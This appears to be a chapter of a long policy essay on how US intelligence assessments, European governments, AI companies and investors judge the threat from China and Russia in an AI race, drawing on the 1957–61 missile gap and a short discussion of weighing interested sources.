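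In Aschenbrenner's ranking, Iran and North Korea matter only as possible thieves of AI. A company choosing a site in the Gulf has to think about Iran before China, while a start-up that hires programmers it has never met may have more to fear from North Korea. These dangers can also grow without any progress in either country, because both gain a better tool whenever an American or Chinese company releases a better open-weight model.

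## How intelligence agencies rank hostile states

Governments learn about foreign threats largely from their own intelligence services, which hold evidence that outsiders cannot check. The 18 agencies of the US intelligence community, coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, publish an Annual Threat Assessment that both sides of the argument over China and Russia quote. Between 2024 and 2026 the agencies changed the order of the threats in the assessment much more than China or Russia changed their behaviour.

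### From raw intelligence to a published judgement

Analysts work from intercepted messages, satellite images, spies' reports and public sources such as foreign newspapers. Their most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a guide for members of Congress, describes how they write one. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, first circulates a paper that sets the questions and assigns the drafting. Representatives of the agencies later review the draft line by line, as the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains, and the agency heads then consider it. An agency that disagrees can add its own view, often in a footnote, but the main conclusions are the Director's official position.

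Arguing over every line forces the agencies to admit where they disagree. It can also make their judgements vaguer, and they can still all be wrong. In 2002 the council wrote an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in about four weeks. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Some disagreed, but all believed Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

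The Annual Threat Assessment covers every threat in one short public document. Congress made it compulsory in December 2020. The Director of National Intelligence must submit it by the first Monday in February, in coordination with the heads of the agencies, and must testify about it in public if the congressional committees ask. It must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex to protect sources and methods. The public often gets it later. The Director's office released the assessment dated 5 February 2024 on 11 March (ODNI 2024), and in 2026 the agencies were still using new information on 14 March, almost six weeks after the deadline.

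ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook for analysts, defines "likely" and "probably" as a 55 to 80 per cent chance, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 per cent. In 2026 the agencies wrote that China "probably" would keep working towards unification with Taiwan that year by means short of conflict. Read literally, this leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that China would do something else, which could mean war or an easing of pressure.

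Analysts can also state high, moderate or low confidence to describe how good their evidence is. The National Intelligence University (2024) found that most agencies used these three levels but disagreed about what should count towards each. In its example of two imaginary countries, an analyst can say with moderate confidence that one will probably invade the other, but it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

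The 2025 and 2026 annual assessments give no confidence levels. In the 2025 assessment, the agencies wrote that the CIA thought COVID-19 was more likely to have come from a research-related accident than from natural infection, but they did not mention that the CIA had said its confidence was low when it announced this view that January.

### The reports of 2024, 2025 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
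|---|---|---|---|
| First topic | China, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea | Drug cartels, terrorists and other criminals | Border security, drugs and migration |
| China | Can compete directly with the United States and change the rules of world order | Most capable of threatening US interests worldwide, but more cautious than Russia, Iran or North Korea | Wants to dominate its region, but also wants stable economic relations with Washington |
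| Russia | Confrontational, but does not want a direct war with NATO | Has the upper hand in Ukraine, with a risk of unintended escalation | Still has the upper hand, but a peace settlement could improve relations with Washington |
| AI | Surveillance, deepfakes, computer viruses and new chemical weapons | China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and Russian deepfakes | China as the "most capable competitor", and AI in choosing military targets |
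| Cooperation among the four states | Russia's closer ties with the others are a major challenge | Growing fast, so a conflict with one could draw in another | Limited and mostly between pairs of states |

In its 2024 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community said that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. The agencies left that sentence out in 2025, when they moved cartels and terrorists to the front, and again in 2026. They have never called the order a ranking, but readers now have more reason to take it as one.

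It is reasonable to rank criminal gangs first, because synthetic opioids killed more than 52,000 people in the United States in the year to October 2024, far more than any hostile state did. But deaths were already falling when the agencies moved drugs up the list. In the 2025 assessment, the 52,000 deaths were nearly 33 per cent fewer than the year before, and the 2026 figure was lower again, at 38,000. The number of deaths therefore cannot explain why drugs moved from near the back of the report to the front, but the arrival of a new president who had campaigned on the border can.

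An elected government may decide which dangers it cares about most, and it would be odd for the agencies to ignore its priorities. It would be much more worrying if the government's preferences changed the agencies' findings. Moving the fentanyl chapter to the front does not change any judgement about China or Russia.

The agencies' view of cooperation among hostile states did change. In 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community said that cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea was uneven but growing more rapidly, and that conflict with one could draw in another. A year later the agencies wrote that "adversary alignment" overstated how closely the four worked together. They had some reason to think so, since none of the other three came to Iran's defence when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. But North Korea had sent more than 11,000 troops to fight for Russia,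 so "limited" understates that relationship. The milder wording also suited an administration that was negotiating with both Beijing and Moscow. The agencies did not explain the change in the published text, although under the rulebook analysts should say when a judgement differs from an earlier one.

The agencies gave AI its own section in their 2026 assessment and called it a defining technology of the century. *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) noted that the assessment contained nothing meaningful about AI in disinformation or election interference. Officials had discussed both at length in 2024, when Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns about Ukraine. The 2026 assessment still lists disinformation among Russia's methods but does not mention the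 use of AI to produce it.

The omission of propaganda is hard to justify, since it is one of Russia's main uses of AI. Defense One connects the omission with the Trump administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation, including the closure of a State Department office. This is plausible, but the agencies may simply have decided that other uses of AI mattered more. Leaving propaganda out makes AI look more like a matter between the United States and China.

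### What a one-year forecast can say about superintelligence

The U.S. Intelligence Community says its annual assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year". The 2026 edition does not mention superintelligence or AGI. The agencies wrote that American leadership in AI brings "first-mover advantage", but they do not say what the advantage is or how long it would last, so the phrase gives very little support to Aschenbrenner's premise of a decisive lead.

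The short horizon is only part of the explanation, because the agencies look much further ahead when they have something to count. They expect the number of foreign missiles that threaten the American homeland to rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also describe the threat quantum computers could pose to current encryption, although no country has built one powerful enough to break it. They could have written a similar passage about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 also implies that something important will happen within about a year of March 2026.

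The agencies' estimates also concern foreign developments and do not directly compare American and foreign strength, according to the Congressional Research Service. This caused trouble before the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that the war would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators on the intelligence committee relied on these assessments and voted against sending troops. A former committee staff member later said that nobody had given the senators an assessment of American forces or told them that stealth aircraft would take part.

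Intelligence agencies have difficulty assessing an AI race because the leading companies are American. They can study China's chip factories and research, but to judge whether China could overtake the United States, they would also need to know about unreleased work at OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI, which tests Chinese and American models, is closer to doing that job than the intelligence community is.

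The National Intelligence Council used to publish *Global Trends* reports, which looked up to twenty years ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that the group that wrote them would close, saying that a draft had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. If the group's work was poor, the government could have replaced its staff. Closing it removed the most obvious place for the government to publish a long-range judgement about superintelligence. Secret assessments may exist, but voters and most researchers cannot use them.

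The annual assessment is good evidence that American agencies see China as the leading foreign competitor in AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether China will build superintelligence first or what would happen if it did.

### Why European governments put Russia first

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China "a sophisticated and persistent challenge". It ranked Iran and North Korea lower, as regional disruptors. Three outside reviewers, including former NATO head George Robertson, led the work for the government, so the review is a defence plan that draws on intelligence rather than an agency's own estimate. Its main lessons about AI came from Ukraine, where drones and software shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. It proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect British sensors and weapons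 by 2027.

The Dutch military intelligence service also puts Russia first. American agencies wrote in their 2026 assessment that most European countries regard Russia as their "greatest and most enduring adversary".

Distance explains much of this. A Russian army could reach the Baltic states by road, and the Netherlands might have to send troops to defend them. Japan is a useful comparison because it is a rich American ally far from Europe. Its 2022 National Security Strategy called China its greatest strategic challenge, North Korea a grave and imminent threat, and Russia a strong security concern. Japan ranked China above Russia, as the United States did, although Russia had invaded Ukraine ten months earlier. The strategy also treated China as the greatest danger but North Korea as the most immediate one.

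But countries at similar distances from Russia do not all agree. Hungary borders Ukraine, but under Viktor Orbán it kept buying Russian gas, delayed European sanctions and opposed sending weapons to Kyiv. Poland, which also borders Ukraine, armed it and roughly doubled its own defence spending as a share of the economy. History and the leaders' political interests explain the difference, rather than geography.

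Politics can even change which countries appear on the list. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service described the United States as a possible security concern for the first time, noting that the US government no longer ruled out using force even against allies. President Trump had repeatedly refused to rule out taking Greenland, a Danish territory, by force. Danish analysts had changed their view of American intentions, since the country's distance from Denmark was the same and its army had been the strongest in the world for decades.

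Distance can explain why Americans worry less than Poles about Russian tanks, but not why the American agencies changed the order of threats or the tone of their reports between 2024 and 2026, because Washington was equally far from Moscow in both years. Changes in the list over time must come from events, new evidence or politics, and the clearest case of politics is the move of drugs to the front in 2025.

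These rankings can differ because of geography or politics without any of them being wrong, since each government is protecting different people. A ranking becomes misleading when someone uses it for another country's decisions, such as by citing the American assessment to argue that Estonia should worry about China first.

### Pressure on the analysts

The rulebook forbids analysts to shape their judgements to suit a policy, and it provides an ombudsman who hears their complaints in confidence. Politicians have tried to bypass such safeguards before. In 1976 the Ford administration let Team B, a panel of outside experts, most of them hardliners, write an analysis of Soviet nuclear forces to compete with the agencies' own. *Breaking the ONE (2022)*, a history of the episode, says scholars usually present it as a case of politicised intelligence, though it was not the only attempt to change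 how the agencies wrote their estimates.

Political pressure on the agencies was more direct in 2025. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. Trump had claimed the opposite when he used a wartime law to deport Venezuelans. In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, and her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. In August the Pentagon removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. His agency's early assessment had found that American strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, but Trump said they had destroyed it.

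Neither dismissal concerned AI, China or Russia, but two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoided writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation, according to *The Straits Times' ‘Little lily pads’ (2026)*. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts avoided, so their account does not show that fear changed any particular sentence about China.

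The same article reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office. The CIA had been the main author of the council's assessments, and the council relied on it heavily for analysis of Iran and Russia. Under ODNI's directive *National Intelligence Council* (2008), the heads of all the agencies were to support the council's assessments. The CIA still shared intelligence and helped with some reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own work. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

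The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments had stayed close to historic levels. The CIA could participate by sharing intelligence and commenting on drafts without writing them, so its reply contradicts the account less than it seems to.

Cooperation has partly recovered. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton, who became Director in August, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats. A US official praised him for recognising the council's value. But two officials said problems from the feud persisted, and Reuters did not report that the CIA had started co-writing assessments again.

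The agencies introduced their 2025 public assessment as an "official, coordinated evaluation" and their 2026 one as an "official evaluation". Dropping "coordinated" may be a small sign of the change, since it happened after the council had lost its main author. It may also mean nothing, because the law still requires coordination and the agencies still said in 2026 that the council had worked with all of them.

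Analysts did not simply write what the White House wanted in the 2026 assessment. The agencies said that Russia saw little reason to stop fighting while it was gaining ground, although Trump had promised a quick peace. They also described Russian sabotage in Europe and China's support for the Russian war effort. Political pressure probably leads the agencies to omit subjects more often than to reverse their findings, and omissions are hard for outsiders to notice.

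### Who decides that a threat is imminent

The Trump administration justified its attack on Iran in February 2026 by saying that Iran posed an imminent threat. The phrase has legal weight because presidents claim the power to act without Congress when they must stop an attack. Joe Kent, who led the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March and said that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

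At a Senate hearing on 18 March, Democrats asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had judged the threat to be imminent. She answered that only the president could decide whether a threat was imminent. Senator Jon Ossoff replied that assessing threats was exactly her responsibility.

Gabbard's position has some merit. Calling a threat "imminent" is partly a judgement about how long a country can safely wait, which depends on its defences, its alternatives and how much risk its leaders will accept. If an attack is 10 per cent likely within a year, one president might strike first and another might add air defences. Unlike an analyst, a president who chooses badly can be voted out.

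But the president's decision rests on facts that the agencies are supposed to supply. They can estimate whether Iran has a weapon, whether its leaders intend to use it and how soon they could. They did some of this in the 2026 assessment, writing that before the war Iran had space rockets it could have used to develop a workable intercontinental missile by 2035, if it had decided to. In February, Trump had said that Iran was working on missiles that would soon reach the United States. A date nine years away that depended on a decision Iran had not made is hard to call soon. But Iran could already hit American bases in the Middle East, so the estimate did not settle whether American troops faced an imminent attack.

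The agencies should state how likely a specific attack is and when it might come, and the president should decide whether that justifies force. If the Director declines to give these estimates, Congress cannot tell whether the president acted on the intelligence or against it.

A president could one day claim that China was about to reach superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes governments sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds. A government considering this would have to judge how close the project was. Because AI progress is harder to observe than missile tests, the public would depend even more on intelligence agencies' estimate, and the president would have more room to replace it with his own.

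### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the same rocket. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. In a special estimate that December, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have up to ten ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten.

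The Soviet missiles did not appear on that schedule, but the agencies kept forecasting large numbers. By August 1960 they could not agree on one forecast, so their estimate included several. These were the approximate figures for Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

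The differences between the estimates followed the services' interests. The Air Force would operate most American long-range missiles and bombers, so a large Soviet force was a good reason to increase its budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest figures. The Congressional Research Service warns that agency perspectives can shape estimates when the result affects the size of American forces, and the missile gap is a clear example. Air Force officers may have sincerely believed their number, since people who work with bombers and missiles every day can easily expect an enemy to value them just as highly.

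John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because secret U-2 flights had not found the missiles, but he could not say so without revealing how much the flights had photographed. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite, which could cover far more territory than an aircraft. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Air Force dissented and said there had been about 50 in the middle of the year.

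Historians usually put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs in 1961 at about four. By that count, the Air Force's forecast of the previous year was 50 times too high, the CIA's nearly 40 times, and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times. The missile gap favoured the United States, which by the autumn of 1961 had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers.

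Budget interests explain why the Air Force's estimate was four times the Army and Navy's, but not why every agency's estimate was far too high. The agencies had all worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the government made missiles a priority, and assumed that it would. The Soviet leadership had instead decided to build only a few of the first model, a huge rocket that took hours to prepare for launch, and wait for a better one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

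The mistake had lasting effects. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's secretary of defense, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own force in the 1960s and passed the United States in number of ICBMs around the end of the decade.

Some current arguments about China repeat the reasoning that failed in 1960. Intelligence agencies then lacked evidence of what Soviet leaders had decided, so they assumed those leaders would act as a determined enemy would. China's power stations and engineers show what it could do if its government put superintelligence ahead of everything else, but an analyst can too easily treat that as a forecast. American AI companies stand to gain from a high estimate of China's programme, as the Air Force did from a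 high estimate of the Soviet one.

The comparison has limits. The agencies corrected the missile estimate within about a year of getting satellite photographs, because a launch site is large and stays in one place. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or recommending videos. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated Soviet progress. In 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

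The estimates of 1960 were badly wrong, but an official reading them could see that the Air Force expected four times as many missiles as the Army and Navy, and could ask why. The public Annual Threat Assessment gives one agreed view of China's AI, with no dissents or confidence levels. Its readers cannot tell whether the agencies disagree about how close China is to the United States in AI, or about whether Chinese leaders are trying to reach superintelligence.

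## Companies, investors and think tanks as judges of the threat

AI companies, investors and research centres also tell the US government what China is doing. They often understand AI better than officials do, and many of them gain or lose money when the government acts on what they say.

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry promoted the idea of a race with China. One co-author told much of the same history in Transformer, a publication another co-author edits. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

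### From a Chinese plan to American export controls

The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to China's 2017 AI plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the coming contest with the space race. In 2018, when senators questioned Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2016 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

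Eric Schmidt also changed his position on China. As chief executive of Google, he wanted the company to stay in the country even after a major cyberattack in 2009, according to Northrop's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). He later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Its 15 members included the chief executive of Oracle and the head of Amazon's cloud business. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, including some of the commissioners' own companies.

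The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, short of the $4 billion that a five-fold rise would have meant. The commission and the research centres around it had more influence on export controls. Transformer cites a Wired report that traced the chip restrictions of October 2022 to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked for the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

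After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of President Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the others. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private briefing with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

Congress heard similar arguments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses presented light regulation as a way to protect American values against China, and several senators then made the same connection. By May 2025 members of both parties were describing AI as a race with China. At a hearing Abiri quotes, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

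Senators may have agreed with the witnesses because many already distrusted China. In a literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) found that the Cold War framing came largely from government officials and policy commentators who treated AI's military uses as a matter of national security. The industry therefore strengthened an existing fear, which China's own plan had helped to start.

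Ó hÉigeartaigh has a stronger case about the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, which does come mainly from Americans. But China's government would not announce a secret programme, so the claim would probably come mainly from Americans even if such a programme existed.

### The reported "AGI Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He reportedly said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, he made the claim repeatedly, and when officials asked for his source he said "I've heard things." An official who investigated the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such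 a programme, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

All these accounts rely on The New Yorker, so they do not confirm one another. The magazine also described the conversations nearly nine years after they took place. But intelligence agencies were able to investigate Altman's alleged claim, because a national programme on that scale would have needed a large budget and many of China's best researchers.

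OpenAI still uses the race with China in its lobbying. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The argument works well for data centres, since the American lead depends partly on compute. For copyright, OpenAI would also have to show that the limits slow American companies enough to affect the race.

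### Contracts and election money

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from their own government and potentially from others. This support involves large sums of money.

| Company or group | Its position on China | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, which sells military software | The United States has "to dominate" in AI | Up to $10 billion in Pentagon contracts |
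| Scale AI, which prepares training data | America must win the "AI war" | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over China's | A Pentagon award of up to $200 million |
| Anthropic | China must not get the best chips | A Pentagon award of up to $200 million, and weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology abroad | Sales of chips to China |
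| Leading the Future, a political fund | Some AI rules would help China to overtake | More than $100 million raised |

The contract figures are mostly maximums, and the government may spend much less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the awards to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google and xAI received similar ones in 2025.

Palantir and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That comparison means little unless it is clear which spending he included, because American private investment in AI is much larger than China's.

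Technology companies have also taken the argument to voters. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded the American Edge Project, which in 2025 ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates.

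Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its purpose as promoting federal instead of state regulation. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was also behind a campaign that paid social media influencers to praise American AI and describe Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises the report. According to *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* in the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video, and some influencers did not disclose who was paying.

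One of the campaign's suggested scripts warned that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs. Neither danger depends on which country reaches superintelligence first. A Chinese app could collect an American family's data even if the United States were ten years ahead, and American AI could also take American jobs. The campaign replaced a claim about military dominance with more familiar worries, so it is a poor guide to whether China is racing to build superintelligence.

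### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

Aschenbrenner has staked his investors' money and his own reputation on his forecasts. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that his fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, and credited him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." Goldman (2026) explained in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund bet on power companies and Bitcoin miners as well as AI. Miners already have the electricity and sites that data centres need.

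The fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and reached $45 billion at its peak. It had borrowed to increase its bets, so when AI shares fell in July it had to sell its publicly traded shares to Ken Griffin's firm, Citadel, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). It lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). By November it managed about $10 billion, roughly half of it invested in Anthropic, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German financial news report.

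Aschenbrenner therefore has a large interest in people believing that AI will improve quickly. In his November letter to investors he predicted as much progress in 2027 as in the previous three years. His stake in the race with China is less direct. Fear of China could persuade the government to approve power stations and data centres faster, and limits on Chinese developers help Anthropic. But "Situational Awareness" also predicted that the government would take over the development of AGI, which could be very bad for Anthropic's shareholders. He would probably have left that out if he were saying whatever suited the fund.

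The fund's results test his forecasts only in part, because they give some evidence of whether investors undervalued AI companies in 2025 but don't show what the Chinese government intends.

### Interests on the other side

Some of the largest companies profit from trade with China. In 2025 the US government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that this led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, which Nvidia put at $4.5 billion. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided", and a lobby group for companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls.

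Nvidia still talks about winning, which it says America does by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, similarly defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Trump's officials used the race to justify selling chips, after Biden's had used it to justify withholding them. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to technology businesses that had earned all they could under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. A company's support for the race framing therefore does not show which policy it wants.

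Some supporters of export controls were not seeking profit. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, works on global catastrophic risks, and its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its supporters can say that it paid for expertise the government lacked, while critics can reply that officials heard from too many people in one network with similar beliefs about AGI.

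The foundation also has ties to companies that could benefit. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. But the funding did not produce a single view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits a RAND draft for his "entente" strategy, in which allied countries would advance quickly while limiting rivals' access to chips. RAND also published James Fearon's argument that superintelligence would probably not defeat nuclear deterrence, a conclusion that undermines the main reason for racing.

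Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article criticises a network that the same foundation funded, which makes the criticism more credible. But the article's call for more international cooperation suits a funder worried about catastrophic AI.

Chinese state media have also adopted the criticism. People's Daily uses the influencer campaign to argue that the United States is inflating the Chinese threat from top to bottom. It quotes the American intelligence agencies as calling China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI, but they wrote "most capable competitor". The Chinese government wants looser chip controls, so its newspapers have an obvious reason to present the threat as an invention, though that does not make Lorenz's report false.

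### Companies as producers of intelligence

AI companies also detect hackers and publish reports about them. A company that runs a model on its own computers has a record of each user's requests. Its staff can find an account that seeks help breaking into a network, then look for others that share its payment details, internet addresses or habits. To work out who is responsible, they compare the accounts' language, working hours, targets and methods with those of known hackers. Identifying the country is usually the least certain step, because hackers can copy one another's methods and work through computers in other countries.

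These reports now reach the top of the US government. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some ransom demands were above $500,000. Anthropic called the attacker a cybercriminal and did not say any state was involved.

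At the Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard cited what appears to be the same case. She said in her written statement (ODNI, 2026) that "cyber actors used an AI tool" in August 2025 to extort the same four kinds of organisation. She did not name Anthropic, Claude or any country, and the example follows a passage about non-state ransomware groups. She also called the attackers "cyber actors" when she spoke at the hearing, according to CNN's transcript (2026).

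Defense One, however, reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation. Neither her written statement nor Anthropic's report supports this. The mistake may have come from confusion with the separate attack on about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. The error matters for ranking threats because a reader of Defense One would count a criminal's extortion as a Chinese attack.

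Gabbard used the case to support the agencies' judgement that AI will increasingly shape hacking, but her listeners could not tell from her wording that a company had published it. Someone who had already read Anthropic's report might take her statement as separate confirmation, although she cited no evidence beyond what Anthropic had said.

Anthropic's attribution of the November case to China is harder to check. Several security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would let others look for the same hackers. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the hackers made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second. The company has evidence that outsiders lack and may well be right about China, but outsiders have to take the attribution largely on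 trust.

AI companies have mixed motives for publishing threat reports. A report on dangerous hackers can make a model look powerful and its developer responsible, and it may support the case for export controls, but it also reveals to customers that criminals found the product useful. Companies cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers, so their reports probably understate the use of open-weight models. Ukraine's government, not an AI company, discovered the LAMEHUG malware.

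### What an interest proves

A claim is weak evidence if the person making it would have made it whether or not it was true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is secretly racing to superintelligence. A defence contractor would make that claim in 95 per cent of cases if it were true and in 90 per cent if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, hearing the contractor should raise the official's estimate to only 31 per cent. If the official instead heard the claim from a more careful source, who would make it in 80 per cent of cases if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, the estimate should rise to 63 per cent.

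The contractor's statement is nearly worthless in this example, but it does not lower the estimate. If a company profits from fear of China, that is a reason to ignore its unsupported claims and look for better evidence, but it is not evidence that China is harmless. Critics of the race sometimes treat a reason to distrust a source as evidence that its claim is false, and so do people who dismiss the critics because Chinese newspapers quote them.

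An American company stood to gain from the government's alarm about China both in OpenAI's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project and in the later accusations of distillation. Officials investigated the first and found nothing, but Reuters examined the second and found support for it, so a company's interest in a claim does not settle whether the claim is true.

Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would also leave few people who know the subject. Someone who believes that AI will transform the world is likely to work for an AI company, invest in one or take a grant to study the risks. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling advanced AI before he started his investment fund, so his investments may have followed from his beliefs.

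The critics are right to worry about repetition. A senator may hear the same claim from a witness, a television advertisement, a former official and a think tank, and count four sources when there is only one. Funding can make a weak claim seem well established this way, even if nobody lies, and the case for the race has much more funding than the case against it.

### Checks that work

Some checks do not require access to secrets.

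- Read the original statement. Anyone who opens Gabbard's testimony can see that the word "China-run" isn't there.
- Ask how the source could know. Anthropic can see what hackers type into Claude, but it cannot see what China's leaders have decided. A company may be reliable about an attack and still be guessing about the strategy behind it.
- Find out how many independent sources there are. A dozen articles about Altman's alleged claim would add nothing if they all relied on The New Yorker.
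- Look for evidence from people who want a different answer. If Nvidia and a supporter of export controls agreed on how many chips Huawei could make, the figure would deserve more trust than either's estimate alone.
- Give extra weight to statements that could cost the speaker something. In 2025 Schmidt and Wang opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, although a project of that kind might have been a valuable customer for Scale AI, which Wang then ran.
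- Compare old predictions with what happened, one subject at a time. Aschenbrenner's record on AI progress is a reason to listen to his next forecast about AI, but his record on governments is much weaker, and whether China will race is a question about a government.

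## Which policies depend on which state is put first

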